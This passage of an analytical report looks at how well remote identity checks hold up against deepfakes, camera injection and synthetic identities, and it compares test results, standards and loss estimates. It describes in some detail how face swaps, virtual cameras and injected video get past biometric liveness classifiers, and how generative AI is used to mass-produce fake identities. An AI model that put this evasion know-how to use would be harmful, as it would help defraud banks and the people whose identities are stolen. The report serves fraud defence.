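The check stops nearly 97% of the attackers, but only about 17% of the people it refuses are attackers (9,670 of 57,190). The rest are genuine users, who outnumber attackers by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many refusals.

The proportion falls further if attacks are rarer. With attackers at 0.1% of applicants, only about 2% of refusals would be attackers.

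A pass makes it much less likely that an applicant is an attacker. Attackers make up 1% of applicants but only 0.035% of those accepted, or about 1 in 2,900.

The same calculation for the other two leading systems, using 0.5% as the upper limit for Paravision's BPCER, shows how much the choice of product matters:

| APCER and BPCER | Attackers accepted | Genuine users refused | Share of refusals that are attackers |
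|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% and 0.5% | 170 | 4,950 | 67% |
| 3.3% and 4.8% | 330 | 47,520 | 17% |
| 0% and 6% | 0 | 59,400 | 14% |

RIVR's APCER measures how often a system accepts the type of fake that works best against it, so the numbers of attackers accepted apply only if every attacker uses that type. A mixture of fakes would be accepted less often. Fakes that RIVR didn't include might be accepted more often, even by the system with a perfect score.

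A firm can't treat a refusal as proof of fraud when five out of six refused applicants are honest. It has to offer them another attempt or send them to a human reviewer. Another attempt helps an honest customer whose first selfie was blurred, but it also lets an attacker try again. Sending all 57,190 people to reviewers is expensive, and the reviewers would have to spot the fakes.

### Bad light and pressure to loosen the check

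Systems can refuse genuine users much more often outside a well-lit test room. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive systems on selfies from 634 volunteers. The Department of Homeland Security funded the research. The vendors had set their systems to refuse about 1% of genuine users, and the researchers counted a system as acceptable if it refused less than 3% on whichever of three phones gave the worst result.

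| Conditions | Systems under 3% | Typical BPCER from the researchers' model |
|---|---|---|
| Office lighting, with staff guiding each photo | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Good lighting, with an app taking the photo automatically | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Low light, with staff guiding each photo | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

The middle row is closest to how people normally open an account, and some of them do it at night. Individual systems differed widely from the typical figures. One refused no genuine users in office lighting but refused 66% in low light on one of the phones. Another refused 44% on one phone even in office lighting.

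For the 990,000 genuine users in the worked example, a change from 1.4% to 5.4% would mean about 39,600 more refusals.

The study included no attacks, so it doesn't show whether bad light also helps attackers. But Howard and colleagues warn that if a firm loosens its settings to stop refusing customers in bad light, it loosens them for everyone, including attackers in perfect light.

A product's test results are hard to apply to a particular bank. RIVR tested fixed configurations that vendors submitted, but a bank that buys the same software may use a different threshold, for example in response to complaints.

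### Do prompts expose a live face swap?

A live face swap can follow instructions, but the false face can slip or blur at an unusual angle, or flicker when something passes in front of it. An instruction can therefore be useful even if the attacker follows it perfectly, because it may produce visual faults that a passive detector can find.

Firc and colleagues tested this idea in a small experiment with six volunteers, who each recorded 6 genuine sessions and 12 attack sessions, for a total of 108. In the attack sessions, one of two face-swap methods replaced the volunteer's face with someone else's in real time, and the altered video entered the check as an injection attack. The researchers matched each volunteer with targets of the same gender and ethnic group to make the swaps more convincing.

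In each session, the person on camera sat still for two seconds, then performed five to nine actions in random order. The actions included head movements, facial expressions, covering part of the face, and combinations of these. A detector that had not been trained on either face-swap method scored how fake the video looked during each part.

The results are given as AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher fakery score than a randomly chosen genuine session, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.878 for the still segment and 0.988 for the average across all the actions. The improvement remained when the researchers left out each volunteer in turn.

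Individual prompts were much less effective. Head movements had a higher AUC than sitting still for both face-swap methods, but with only six volunteers the difference could be due to chance. Facial expressions made no clear difference. Against one of the methods, one kind of prompt had a lower AUC than sitting still (0.840 compared with 0.910). Firc and colleagues suspect that the method has a feature for handling that kind of prompt, but they didn't test it with the feature switched off, and they treat the finding as exploratory.

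No single category of prompt came close to 0.988 against either method. Much of the overall gain may therefore come from averaging the detector's scores over several actions and a longer stretch of video, which reduces the effect of individual errors. The experiment compared the actions with only two seconds of stillness, and a longer recording of stillness might have closed some of the gap. The evidence for collecting more footage is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular gesture.

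The researchers' complete system, which also required users to finish every action in time, accepted 2 of the 72 attacks (an APCER of 2.8%) and refused 4 of the 36 genuine sessions (a BPCER of 11.1%). The ISO/IEC definition of APCER does not strictly cover injected video. A bank would find the BPCER hard to accept, since it is more than twice the limit in RIVR. Both rates are based on only a few errors, and the researchers had excluded sessions in which someone ran out of time.

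Attackers also typically took about one second longer to complete each action, partly because generating the false face takes time. Response time alone gave an AUC of 0.732, which is too weak to decide a case but could add to other evidence. The delay will vary with the attacker's equipment, and an honest customer with a slow phone may also respond late.

Firc and colleagues recommend combining passive analysis with short, random actions that the customer performs, and retesting those actions as face-swap methods change. Gestures that exposed deepfakes a few years ago may now do little to help a firm distinguish a real face from a fake one.

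## What stops fake video that never passes through a camera?

In an injection attack, the attacker controls the video's source as well as its content. Suppose a fraudster has an old recording of the victim talking into a webcam. If the fraudster plays it on a screen in front of a phone, the phone also records moiré patterns and reflections from the screen, which liveness software can detect. If the fraudster feeds the recording directly into the check, the software receives clean, genuine video of a living face, even though the recording is old and the person in it isn't the applicant.

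Good liveness checks may encourage this kind of attack. According to Biometric Update, Kévin Carta, the director of CLR Labs, said in 2024 that the best checks easily recognise a video on a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera.

ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first draft of an international standard on the subject, describes two ways to inject video. The attacker can replace the camera with something the system accepts as a camera, or let a real camera record and then swap the data. Both are possible because the camera belongs to the applicant. A bank can inspect the cameras in its own branches but not the phone of someone applying from home. The draft concludes that an app can never verify with certainty that its data came from a real camera.

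Some defences try to block the injection, while others look for signs that the injected video is fake. The draft recommends using both, so that an attacker needs a way to inject video and a convincing fake.

### How capable are the attackers' tools?

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reviewed 17 face-swapping tools and 8 camera injection tools. The researchers gathered them from darknet forums, Telegram and other social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Most of the face-swapping tools were meant for entertainment or creative work, and few could do everything that a live identity check demands:

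| Capability | Face-swapping tools (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Swap faces in real time | 5 |
| Swap in real time and feed the result into a live check | 3 |
| Preserve subtle facial expressions | 6 |
| Use improved blending or cope better with poor light | 2 |
| Clone a voice | 0 |

The injection tools ranged in price from free to about $3,000. Only three of the eight could stream live video, and most struggled to stay in sync with random prompts. According to the study, most seemed unable to reliably beat modern systems that use changing prompts and check the integrity of the app.

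The researchers assessed the face-swapping tools from the tools' own websites and documentation and did not run them against identity checks, so this is weaker evidence than a test. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, so the real capabilities may be lower. But criminals may keep their best tools private, and face-swapping software has had more than a year and a half to improve since the collection ended. The World Economic Forum mentions some testing of the injection tools but gives no success rates, and it did not try them against every commercial product.

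According to the study's executive summary, some tools can already undermine digital KYC, but the detailed assessment supports this only as a possibility.

Companies that sell liveness checks often make stronger claims. In December 2025, one of them, iProov (2025), announced that an attack by its own testers had confirmed a critical vulnerability in remote know-your-customer (KYC) checks, "exposing users worldwide". The testers used face-swapped video and a virtual camera, which is software that imitates a camera. SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports that the testers completed an identity check under a false name in a test environment.

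MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, published the attack as a case study in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to the catalogue's entry on the underlying technique, *Generate Deepfakes*, generative AI has made it easier to produce deepfakes, including in real time, that can evade biometric identity checks.

The case study and the World Economic Forum's assessment can both be right. One successful attack shows that a check can fail, but not how often attackers succeed, how many attempts the testers needed or whether other products would have failed too. iProov also has a commercial interest in making buyers doubt its competitors' checks.

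Vendors' growth figures need similar care. The World Economic Forum cites two vendors' figures for injection attacks, a 783% rise in 2024 reported by iProov and an 88% rise in 2025 reported by Jumio. These percentages don't show how many attacks there were, since a rise from 12 to 106 would also be 783%. Vendors can count only the attacks they detect, so some of the growth may come from better detection.

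### Checking the device and the camera

An identity app can look for signs that someone has modified it or removed the phone's built-in security restrictions. It can also check whether the "phone" is really a program running on a computer, or whether other software is intercepting the app's requests to the camera.

These checks assume that the attacker can't hide the changes, which is a strong assumption when the attacker owns the phone that runs the checking code. They still make attacks harder. Four of the eight injection tools in the World Economic Forum's study needed the phone's restrictions removed, which apps can usually detect. The other four were said not to need this, but some left other traces. These counts of tools don't show what share of attacks an integrity check would stop.

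A related check, which tries to tell a real camera from a virtual one, has measured error rates. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system made by the identity company Verigram for checks in a web browser. The system requests changes to camera settings such as the frame rate, then records how the camera responds and how long it takes, without using the picture. A physical camera usually needs time to adjust its hardware, while a virtual one only has to run code.

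The researchers collected 32,812 sessions, of which they labelled 2,812 as attacks, and set aside a fifth of the data for testing. The results depended heavily on the threshold:

| Attacks accepted (APCER) | Genuine sessions refused (BPCER) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Even at the loosest setting, the system wrongly refused about one genuine session in seven, and at the stricter settings its result would be useless as a reason to reject anyone. The last row is also unreliable because the test portion had only about 560 attacks, and 0.1% of 560 is less than one attack.

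About 90% of the genuine sessions came from phones, compared with 43% of the attacks, so the system may have learned partly to distinguish phones from computers. If so, it could mistake honest customers on laptops for attackers. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues report that a larger training set gave noticeably better results, but they don't give the figures.

They assume that attackers won't falsify the camera's responses because doing so, though possible in theory, would probably take more effort than it is worth. That may be true for someone opening a single account, but a group that plans to open thousands can reuse the same work for all of them.

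The researchers suggest using the check at a loose setting, as one of several layers. A suspicious response could then trigger a harder liveness test instead of a refusal.

### Tying the video to one session

A firm can also try to make sure that the video belongs to the current session. Its server sends random instructions to the phone in encrypted form and checks that the person on screen follows them in time. The app can digitally sign the video so that the server can detect any changes made on the way.

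Fake videos are harder to prepare in advance when the app can ask for actions in many different orders. If the app only ever asks people to turn left and right, an attacker can prepare a video for each of the two orders. Five different actions can come in 120 orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The ISO/IEC draft suggests having more than a hundred possible orders, and says the server should choose the order because an attacker could change a choice made on the phone.

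This defence works only if the attacker prepares the video in advance or interferes with it on its way to the server. An attacker using a live face swap can follow instructions as they arrive. A signature doesn't help either if the fake video replaces the camera's output before the app signs it.

Random instructions still force the attacker to generate the fake live, which usually leaves more visible faults than a video perfected over days. In Firc and colleagues' small injected-video experiment, the system with random instructions accepted under 3% of attacks but refused about 11% of genuine sessions.

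### Comparing the video with the phone's movement

When people take a selfie for an identity check, they tend to raise the phone towards an upright position, hold it fairly still while the app confirms the picture, and then lower it. The phone's motion sensors record these movements. A virtual phone running on a computer may report no movement, and a phone fixed to a stand will be suspiciously still.

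Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues (2026), in *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, tested whether software could use this difference. They recorded 375 genuine selfie captures from 30 people, who all sat down and used the same model of phone. They did not inject any video. Instead they used 35 stand-ins for attacks, in which the movement was missing, unusual or out of step with the selfie. The detector that accepted the fewest attacks overall gave these results:

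| Stand-in for an attack | Attempts | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Phone on a table or stand, filming a face on another screen | 6 | 0% |
| Phone held in the hand, filming another screen | 11 | 18.2% |
| Genuine movement, with the time of the selfie shifted by 1.5 to 3 seconds | 18 | 77.8% |

The detector had a reported overall false acceptance rate (FAR) of 32.0% and refused 2.37% of genuine captures. This FAR gives each type of attack equal weight. The detector accepted 16 of the 35 attack attempts, so the rate is 46% if every attempt counts equally.

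The perfect score in the first row is limited evidence because it comes from only six attacks. A detector that missed a third of such attacks would still catch all six about 9% of the time.

Comparing video with movement assumes that the attacker replaces the video but not the motion data. An attacker who injects video into a real, altered phone while holding it will produce natural movement, and Rantahalvari and colleagues say their claims don't cover this attack. They also cite earlier research in which an app falsified motion data on Android phones, although some of the methods it used no longer work. They recommend using motion only as supporting evidence, which seems right given these results. The main advantage of checking motion is that customers don't have to do anything extra.

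### Recognising the camera by its noise

Every camera sensor leaves its own faint, fixed pattern in the images it takes, because its pixels differ slightly in how strongly they respond to light. Software can extract this pattern by averaging several images. Mukherjee and Mohanty (2025), in *Addressing deepfake issue in selfie-banking through camera-based authentication*, propose that a bank store the pattern when a customer registers, then check at each login that the new selfie came from the same camera.

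The test used three cameras, with each camera's pattern extracted from 15 to 20 images. A similarity score of 50 or more counted as a match. Genuine images from all three cameras passed, and deepfakes made from a photograph taken with the same camera failed.

The margin between genuine and deepfake scores varied widely by camera. The genuine score was 189 and the deepfake's was 0.4 for the webcam, but they were 102 and 45 for the laptop camera, where the deepfake came close to passing. Three cameras are too few to estimate error rates, and Mukherjee and Mohanty give none.

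The method assumes that the attacker doesn't have the customer's camera and can't copy its noise pattern into a fake. It also assumes that the bank has already registered the camera, so it can protect existing accounts but can't check new applicants, who have no registered camera to compare with. A fraudster who opens an account would register their own camera.

### Comparing the video with a trusted photograph

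A bank verifying a new customer has one earlier image of them, the portrait on their identity document. Ordinary face matching checks whether the portrait and the selfie show the same person, and a good face swap passes that test. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) describes software that looks instead at how the match changes during a video, because a deepfake's apparent identity may waver slightly in ways that a real face's does not. It turns every frame into a vector, as ordinary face matching does, and measures how the vectors differ from the portrait's and from one frame to the next.

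The researchers trained the detector on 403 real videos and 850 fake ones from a Korean dataset, then tested it on 40 people who weren't in the training data. Its AUC was 0.957 in that test, but fell to between 0.76 and 0.85 on three other datasets. At 0.76, the detector would rate a real video as more suspicious than a fake about one time in four. The paper doesn't report false acceptance or rejection rates, so a bank couldn't use the results to predict how many attackers or customers would pass.

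The registered photograph also seems to have helped less than the paper's summary suggests. Adding it raised the AUC on the Korean data from 0.942 to 0.954. Using a better face recognition model raised the AUC much more, from 0.814 to 0.954.

The detector's main strength was that its performance dropped little on poor images. Heavy blur lowered its AUC on one of the other datasets by about 0.04, while the AUCs of two detectors that had done better on clear video fell by 0.29 and 0.34. This matters for phone video, which is often blurred or compressed.

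Amada and colleagues assume that the registered image is genuine. That is probably true if an attacker has stolen a real passport, but it is false if the attacker has put an invented face on a forged document and made a deepfake to match. The assumption would be much safer if the system read the signed portrait from a passport chip instead of photographing a plastic card.

### What a laboratory test proves

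The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published the first specification for testing these defences, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099), in 2024. It approved the specification provisionally for three years and planned to ask its members in late 2026 whether to turn it into a full European Standard.

An ISO/IEC standard, numbered 25456, is due to follow. Injection is partly a biometric problem and partly a cybersecurity one, so ISO set up a joint group with experts from both fields, according to Biometric Update. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a post that the testing laboratory iBeta sponsored, says that publication is planned for 2027. The 2025 draft builds on the European text and sets out three levels of testing, although the figures in the two documents may differ:

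| Level | Types of fake tried | Injection methods tried | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Basic | None required | None required | Self-assessment, or 2 to 3 days at a laboratory |
| 2, Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days |
| 3, High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days |

At Levels 2 and 3, the laboratory first looks for a way to inject video. If it finds one, it injects a range of fakes, such as replayed recordings and deepfakes. It also runs at least 300 genuine transactions, because a product could stop every attack by refusing everyone. The draft recommends that a product refuse no more than 15% of genuine users.

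A product fails if the laboratory finds a working attack, can repeat it, and rates its difficulty at or below the level of the test. The laboratory rates an attack by adding up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment it needs, for how hard it is to get access to the product and to the victim's face data, and for whether a human is watching. It scores developing the attack separately from repeating it.

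Suppose an expert needs up to a week and some specialised equipment to develop an attack, and someone less skilled can then repeat it within a day using the same equipment. If nothing else about the attack is difficult, it scores 19 points:

| | Developing the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 |
| Equipment | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 9 |

Attacks that score 10 to 19 count as basic, and those that score 30 to 39 count as substantial. Level 2 is fairly demanding to pass, because the product must withstand attacks that take considerably more effort than this one.

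A pass means the laboratory found no repeatable attack at or below that level in the time it had. It doesn't mean the product stops every injection, or any particular percentage of them. If a harder attack succeeds, the product still passes, and the weakness counts as residual risk. The draft doesn't require an APCER for injected video, so a buyer can't compare a pass with the error rates from RIVR. The developer may also keep the report private.

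Products can pass for different reasons. iProov (2026) points out that some block injected video from entering the check, while others let it in but recognise it as fake. Under the draft, a laboratory that can't find a way to inject video doesn't have to test any fakes. A product may therefore pass without anyone checking whether it can recognise a deepfake, which could leave it vulnerable if attackers later find a way in.

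iBeta doesn't mind which part of a system stops an attack, as long as something does. That is reasonable for judging a product today, but a buyer who wants to know how it will cope with new attacks should ask which defence did the work.

SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the Swedish edition of the European specification, excludes presentation attacks, which have their own standard. It also excludes testing of cryptographic protections such as secure hardware, so passing is weak evidence that a developer has implemented them well. ISO/IEC is preparing a separate standard, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, on testing deepfake detectors.

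A company has to follow a CEN specification only if another rule or a contract requires it. One such rule is ETSI TS 119 461, a European standard for proving identity in trust services, such as those that issue certificates for electronic signatures. Rantahalvari and colleagues say that it requires independent testing against CEN/TS 18099. iBeta says that Europe is moving towards a deadline for mandatory testing of injection detection providers, and that this is pushing vendors to get tested. The US customer identification rule for banks contains no such requirement.

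### Are checks in a web browser weaker than checks in an app?

Many firms let customers prove their identity in a web browser, without installing an app. Security specialists often consider this less secure, with good technical reason. An app can read the phone's motion sensors, inspect the device for changes and control the camera in more detail. It may also receive the raw image before the phone processes it. A web page has less access to the device, and if it is open on a computer, the attacker can choose from many programs that imitate a camera. The ISO/IEC draft describes imitating a camera as harder on a phone, but still possible.

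The World Economic Forum's study also found that some injection tools could get past browser checks but generally failed against modern checks built into an app. It recommends that firms use apps where they have the choice, but it doesn't report the number of attempts against either kind of check.

Running an identity check in an app does not by itself make it safe. iProov's testers beat a mobile check, and the ISO/IEC draft describes an example attack on an Android app that asks users to turn, smile and blink.

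Part of the difference may also come from the device, not the browser. Most of the draft's argument compares computers with phones, and a browser check on a phone falls between the two. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues tested only browser sessions, while Rantahalvari and colleagues tested only an app and used different attacks, so their error rates can't show how much safer an app is. To measure that, a laboratory would have to run the same attacks against the browser and app versions of one product.

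A firm that offers both an app and a browser version also loses the app's advantage against attackers who choose the browser, unless it adds other checks for people who apply that way. It may still need the browser version for customers without a suitable phone.

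## Why are invented people harder to catch than stolen identities?

Face checks do little to catch a synthetic identity because there is no real owner to compare the applicant with. Detection therefore depends largely on records, but in the United States, applying for credit can create a record for an invented person.

### How an application becomes evidence

The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) describes a typical invented customer called Sam, a 30-year-old copywriter with a wife and two children. Sam's Social Security number belongs to a five-year-old and came from a data breach. His name, birth date and documents are fictitious, and his address is a post office box.

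The real number matters most, because US lenders and agencies use it to tell people apart. Fraudsters prefer numbers that belong to children, elderly people or homeless people, who rarely look at their credit records. The central bank divides the life of such an identity into five steps:

1. The fraudster assembles the identity from stolen or invented details.
2. The fraudster applies for credit. The lender asks a credit bureau, which has no history for this person, so the lender usually refuses. But the enquiry causes the bureau to open a file.
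3. The fraudster keeps applying until a lender agrees, sometimes one that specialises in risky borrowers.
4. The fraudster repays on time for months or years, and the credit limits rise.
5. The fraudster "busts out", which means drawing all the available credit and disappearing.

Bureaus open a file for a new applicant because most new applicants are real, such as school leavers and immigrants. The next lender then treats that file as confirmation that the person exists. Later entries may be accurate, since someone did open a card and pay the bills, but they all depend on a first application that nobody compared with the government's record. The bureau also assumes that the first person to apply with a number is its rightful holder, so a child whose number was used may later have to prove that it is theirs.

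Until 2011, the first three digits of a Social Security number showed which state its holder came from. The government now assigns numbers at random, so checking those digits against an applicant's home state no longer works for newer numbers.

Meeting the applicant in person doesn't solve the problem either. The Federal Reserve's *Mitigating Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2020) cites a study by the fraud-detection company ID Analytics, which found that only half of synthetic identities apply for credit through digital channels.

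### Why nobody complains

Someone who steals a working adult's identity has to spend quickly, before the victim sees the bills. With a synthetic identity, nobody else receives the bills, so the fraudster can wait, and the lender sees a good customer until the last step.

When an invented borrower defaults, the lender has nobody to pursue. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* points out that the lender may be unable to tell an invented borrower from a real one who has chosen to stop paying, so it often records the loss as an ordinary bad debt. This keeps the fraud out of the statistics. It also makes the next fraud harder to stop, because the lender doesn't know to search for other accounts with the same number, address or phone.

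ID Analytics estimated in 2019 that traditional fraud models missed 85% to 95% of likely synthetic applicants. The estimate depends on the company's own method of deciding who was synthetic. Software built to detect synthetic identities can do better. A credit union told the Federal Reserve that its tool flagged about 85% of synthetic applications in early tests.

Fraud with invented identities still hurts people, but later. The Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) mentions children whose credit is already damaged when they reach adulthood, and consumers who pay higher prices to cover the losses.

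Some fraudsters falsely claim to be victims of identity theft so that the credit bureau removes a bad debt from the file, and then use the identity again. This is called "credit washing". *The New Plan to Combat Synthetic Identity Fraud*, by the credit bureau TransUnion, reports that removals of written-off debts at consumers' request rose by 595% between January 2024 and June 2026. Accounts opened after such a removal went bad early 12.5% of the time, compared with 3.7% for similar accounts. Some of these requests must come from genuine victims, so the increase is not a count of synthetic identities.

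### Why the loss estimates differ so much

Published US figures for synthetic identity fraud range from $182 million to $35 billion. The lowest comes from suspicious activity reports that financial institutions sent to FinCEN, according to *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024) by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The highest comes from FiVerity, an anti-fraud platform, and appears in the Federal Reserve's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Increases Synthetic Identity Fraud Threats*.

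Several others fall in between. The consultancy Auriemma estimated lenders' losses for 2016, and a Federal Reserve announcement gave a figure for 2020. Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* covers a study by Datos Insights and the identity company Mitek. TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) instead measures the credit that synthetic identities could draw on.

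| Origin | Amount | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN | $182 million | 2021 | Suspicious activity in about 3,000 reports on synthetic identities |
| TransUnion | $2.6 billion | End of 2025 | Credit available to synthetic identities through car loans, bank cards, store cards and unsecured personal loans |
| Datos Insights and Mitek | $2.94 billion | 2025 | Losses on unsecured credit |
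| Auriemma | $6 billion | 2016 | Lenders' credit losses |
| Federal Reserve announcement | $20 billion | 2020 | Financial institutions' losses |
| FiVerity | $35 billion | 2023 | Losses, with no breakdown in the Federal Reserve's paper |

FinCEN's total is almost certainly too low, because it includes only cases that an institution recognised and reported. Auriemma put the average loss at $15,000, which implies about 400,000 cases in 2016 ($6 billion divided by $15,000), more than 100 times the number of reports in 2021.

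TransUnion's figure doesn't measure losses. Some of the credit it counts may never be drawn, and it may omit credit that fraudsters drew and abandoned earlier in the year. Such omissions could explain why Datos Insights and Mitek's number is larger even though it excludes car loans.

FiVerity's $35 billion figure is harder to reconcile with the others. TransUnion found $3.0 billion of available credit at the end of 2023, less than a tenth as much. For both to be right, most of the losses would have to come from products that TransUnion doesn't measure, such as business loans, or from identities that it failed to recognise. That is possible, but FiVerity has a commercial interest in the problem, and the Federal Reserve doesn't explain how the company reached its total. A few billion dollars a year is the more credible range for US lenders, because it comes from estimates that define what they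 count.

Inconsistent definitions add to the confusion. The Federal Reserve's 2019 paper counts slightly altered real details as a synthetic identity but notes that experts disagree about what belongs in the category.

It isn't clear that the problem is growing in lending. TransUnion's measure rose from $2.0 billion at the end of 2021 to $3.1 billion at the end of 2024, then fell to $2.4 billion by June 2026. Yet the Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?* cites an industry report of an eightfold worldwide increase in 2025. The article gives no case numbers, so the increase may reflect a low starting point or better detection. TransUnion suggests criminals may be moving to less prepared sectors, such as education and healthcare, but its figures cover only lending.

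### What generative AI adds, and what it can't

Criminals could invent people in bulk before generative AI. In a case described in the Federal Reserve's 2019 paper, the US Department of Justice charged 18 people in 2013 over a credit card fraud. Prosecutors said the group had created more than 7,000 false identities.

AI reduces the work of creating and maintaining invented identities. According to the central bank's paper on generative AI, software can recombine stolen names, addresses, birth dates and numbers to get as many identities as possible from one set of data. It can then produce payslips, utility bills, photographs and voices for each one. *What Is Real?* adds that criminals can use AI to apply to many institutions at once, hold natural conversations with staff and, while the accounts mature, run everyday transactions through them.

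The same invented face can also appear on the licence, in the selfie and on a social media page, which removes a mismatch that a reviewer might have noticed.

AI can also adjust an identity after a lender rejects it. The Federal Reserve gives the example of a 70-year-old applicant whose credit history is suspiciously new. A later birth year makes the applicant more plausible to a lender. But AI can't make the new birth date match the one in the government's register, because generating a document doesn't add an entry there.

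Synthetic identities are also "shallow", according to the Boston Fed, because they lack the old email addresses, utility bills and even fishing licences that real people have. Software can check for this history, which helps catch identities made last month but is less useful against those a fraudster has maintained for five years. Automation makes it easier to maintain them that long. A strict test would also turn away young adults and recent immigrants, which is why the Federal Reserve's 2020 paper warns lenders against relying on any one sign.

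The central bank's assessment of AI is plausible but is based on expert interviews and published research. It doesn't measure how many synthetic identities involve AI, or how many more of them succeed because of it.

### Asking the authority that issued the number

A lender can avoid relying on the credit file by asking the US Social Security Administration, which issues the numbers, whether the name, birth date and number belong together. The agency has offered an electronic service for this since June 2020. A lender sends the three details with the applicant's consent, and the service returns a yes or no, along with a warning if the number's holder is dead. Sam would fail this check because his number belongs to a child with a different name and birth date. A credit bureau might confirm all three details, because Sam's own applications supplied them.

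Lenders have used the service much less than the agency expected. The agency had projected 123 direct users and 1.1 billion checks for the 2021 fiscal year. GAO found that by fiscal 2023 the service had 25 direct users and handled 76.8 million checks a year, mostly for about 946 financial institutions that used it through intermediaries. The US has roughly 9,000 banks and credit unions, though the largest handle a disproportionate share of applications. The Social Security Administration's *Notice of Tier Fee Decrease* (2025) projected 68 million checks a year, so the agency didn't expect rapid growth.

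GAO interviewed 16 companies about the service, and 15 of them complained about the fees. To save money, several used it only for riskier customers or products. Ten also said that a "no" without an explanation was hard to interpret, since it could mean fraud, a typing error or a different version of the applicant's name.

Suppose 500 of 100,000 applicants are synthetic and all of them fail the check, while 2% of the 99,500 genuine applicants fail because of mistakes or name changes. Of the 2,490 applicants who fail, only 500, or about 20%, are synthetic.

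The agency has since addressed both complaints. In April 2025 it cut the fees to 51 cents a check for 10,000 checks, and the largest users can pay about 3 cents a check. Since 31 May 2025, it has also specified which details failed to match when it answers "no", according to the Social Security Administration's *Addendum to the Supporting Statement*. A wrong surname alone may mean that the applicant has recently married, while a wrong name and birth date together are much more suspicious. Lenders must not share this information with the applicant.

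Other limits remain:

- Only financial institutions and firms acting for them can use the service, and only for credit or certain other purposes defined in law. Phone companies can't use it to check new customers.
- The number's holder must consent, but the agency doesn't confirm who is consenting. A fraudster can sign in the holder's name.
- A match shows that the three details belong together, not that they belong to the applicant. The agency's user agreement says that a match "does not provide proof or confirmation of identity".

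The check therefore pushes fraudsters back to ordinary identity theft, because they need a real person's complete details to get a "yes". If they use a child's details, the true birth date shows that the applicant is too young to borrow. If they use an adult's, that person may notice, and a lender could compare the applicant's face with the person's official photo.

### What changes with a population register

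The Federal Reserve said in a 2019 paper that synthetic identities tend to be more common in the US than elsewhere because US identification relies heavily on fixed personal details, such as Social Security numbers. The paper gives no figures for other countries, but the reasoning is sound, because anyone who learns a fixed number can use it.

In Estonia, by contrast, a population register gives every resident a personal code, and identity cards carry a chip with cryptographic keys. Customers opening an account online can use the card and a PIN to prove they control one of the keys. The bank receives a certificate that ties the key to a name and personal code. A fraudster can't combine one person's code with another name, because no valid certificate would contain that combination, and applying for credit doesn't create one.

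Requiring an Estonian ID card makes it much harder to invent a person, but a criminal may still trick a cardholder into approving a login, or pay them for the use of their card. Banks also need another method for foreign customers without an Estonian ID.

The register must also be accurate. Sweden issues coordination numbers to people who deal with its authorities but aren't registered as residents. It now distinguishes holders who have proved their identity from those who haven't, since no one can tell from the number alone how carefully an official checked the person.

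### Companies that exist only on paper

A customer can also be a company, and *What Is Real?* includes invented entities in its definition of synthetic identity fraud. The Federal Reserve's earlier papers describe criminals who set up sham businesses to obtain card terminals and run fraudulent cards through them. A fictitious business can also extend credit to a synthetic person, which improves that person's credit history.

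Checking an official register works less well for companies than for people. An invented person has no entry, but an invented company can have a genuine one, because registration is what creates a company. A certificate of registration proves that someone filed the required information and that the company is a legal entity, but not that it has staff, customers or an honest owner. Many shell companies, which have few assets and little or no business activity, serve lawful purposes such as holding property, so a bank can't simply refuse them all.

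AI can generate a website, invoices and correspondence for a shell company. It can't provide a register entry for an invented person, but anyone can get one for a company by filing the forms and paying the fee.

The bank therefore has to find out who the company's beneficial owners are, meaning the people who ultimately own or control it, even if other names appear on the paperwork. US banks must generally identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company customer, and one person who manages it. If five people each own 20%, the bank may have to identify only the manager.

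A government register of beneficial owners lets the bank check the customer's answers. The US planned one that would cover most small companies, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the country from reporting. EU member states have registers that banks can consult, although the EU's highest court ended unrestricted public access in 2022.

The UK has published company owners' names since 2016, but for years it accepted them without checking that the people existed. In November 2025 it began requiring directors and owners to verify their identity, with a year's transition for existing companies. An invented person can no longer become a director just by filling in a form. But many directors verify themselves by scanning a document and their face with a phone, so the company register now depends partly on the same kind of remote check that banks use for customers. Verification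 also doesn't show that the named owner is in charge, because a real person can pass every check and then take instructions from someone else.

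## How often does AI-generated identity fraud succeed in practice?

There is no reliable public figure for how often AI-generated identity fraud succeeds, though several published figures are easy to mistake for one. Testers can measure how often an identity check accepts a fake because they know which applicants are fake. A bank knows only about the frauds it refuses and those discovered later, and the rest look like ordinary customers.

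### Attempts, detections, accounts and losses

A headline about "deepfake fraud" could use the number of attempts, detected attempts or successful account openings, or the amount of money lost. Suppose fraudsters send a lender 1,000 applications with deepfaked faces in a year. The lender's software flags 900, and the other 100 become accounts. The fraudsters borrow €80,000 through those accounts and never repay it.

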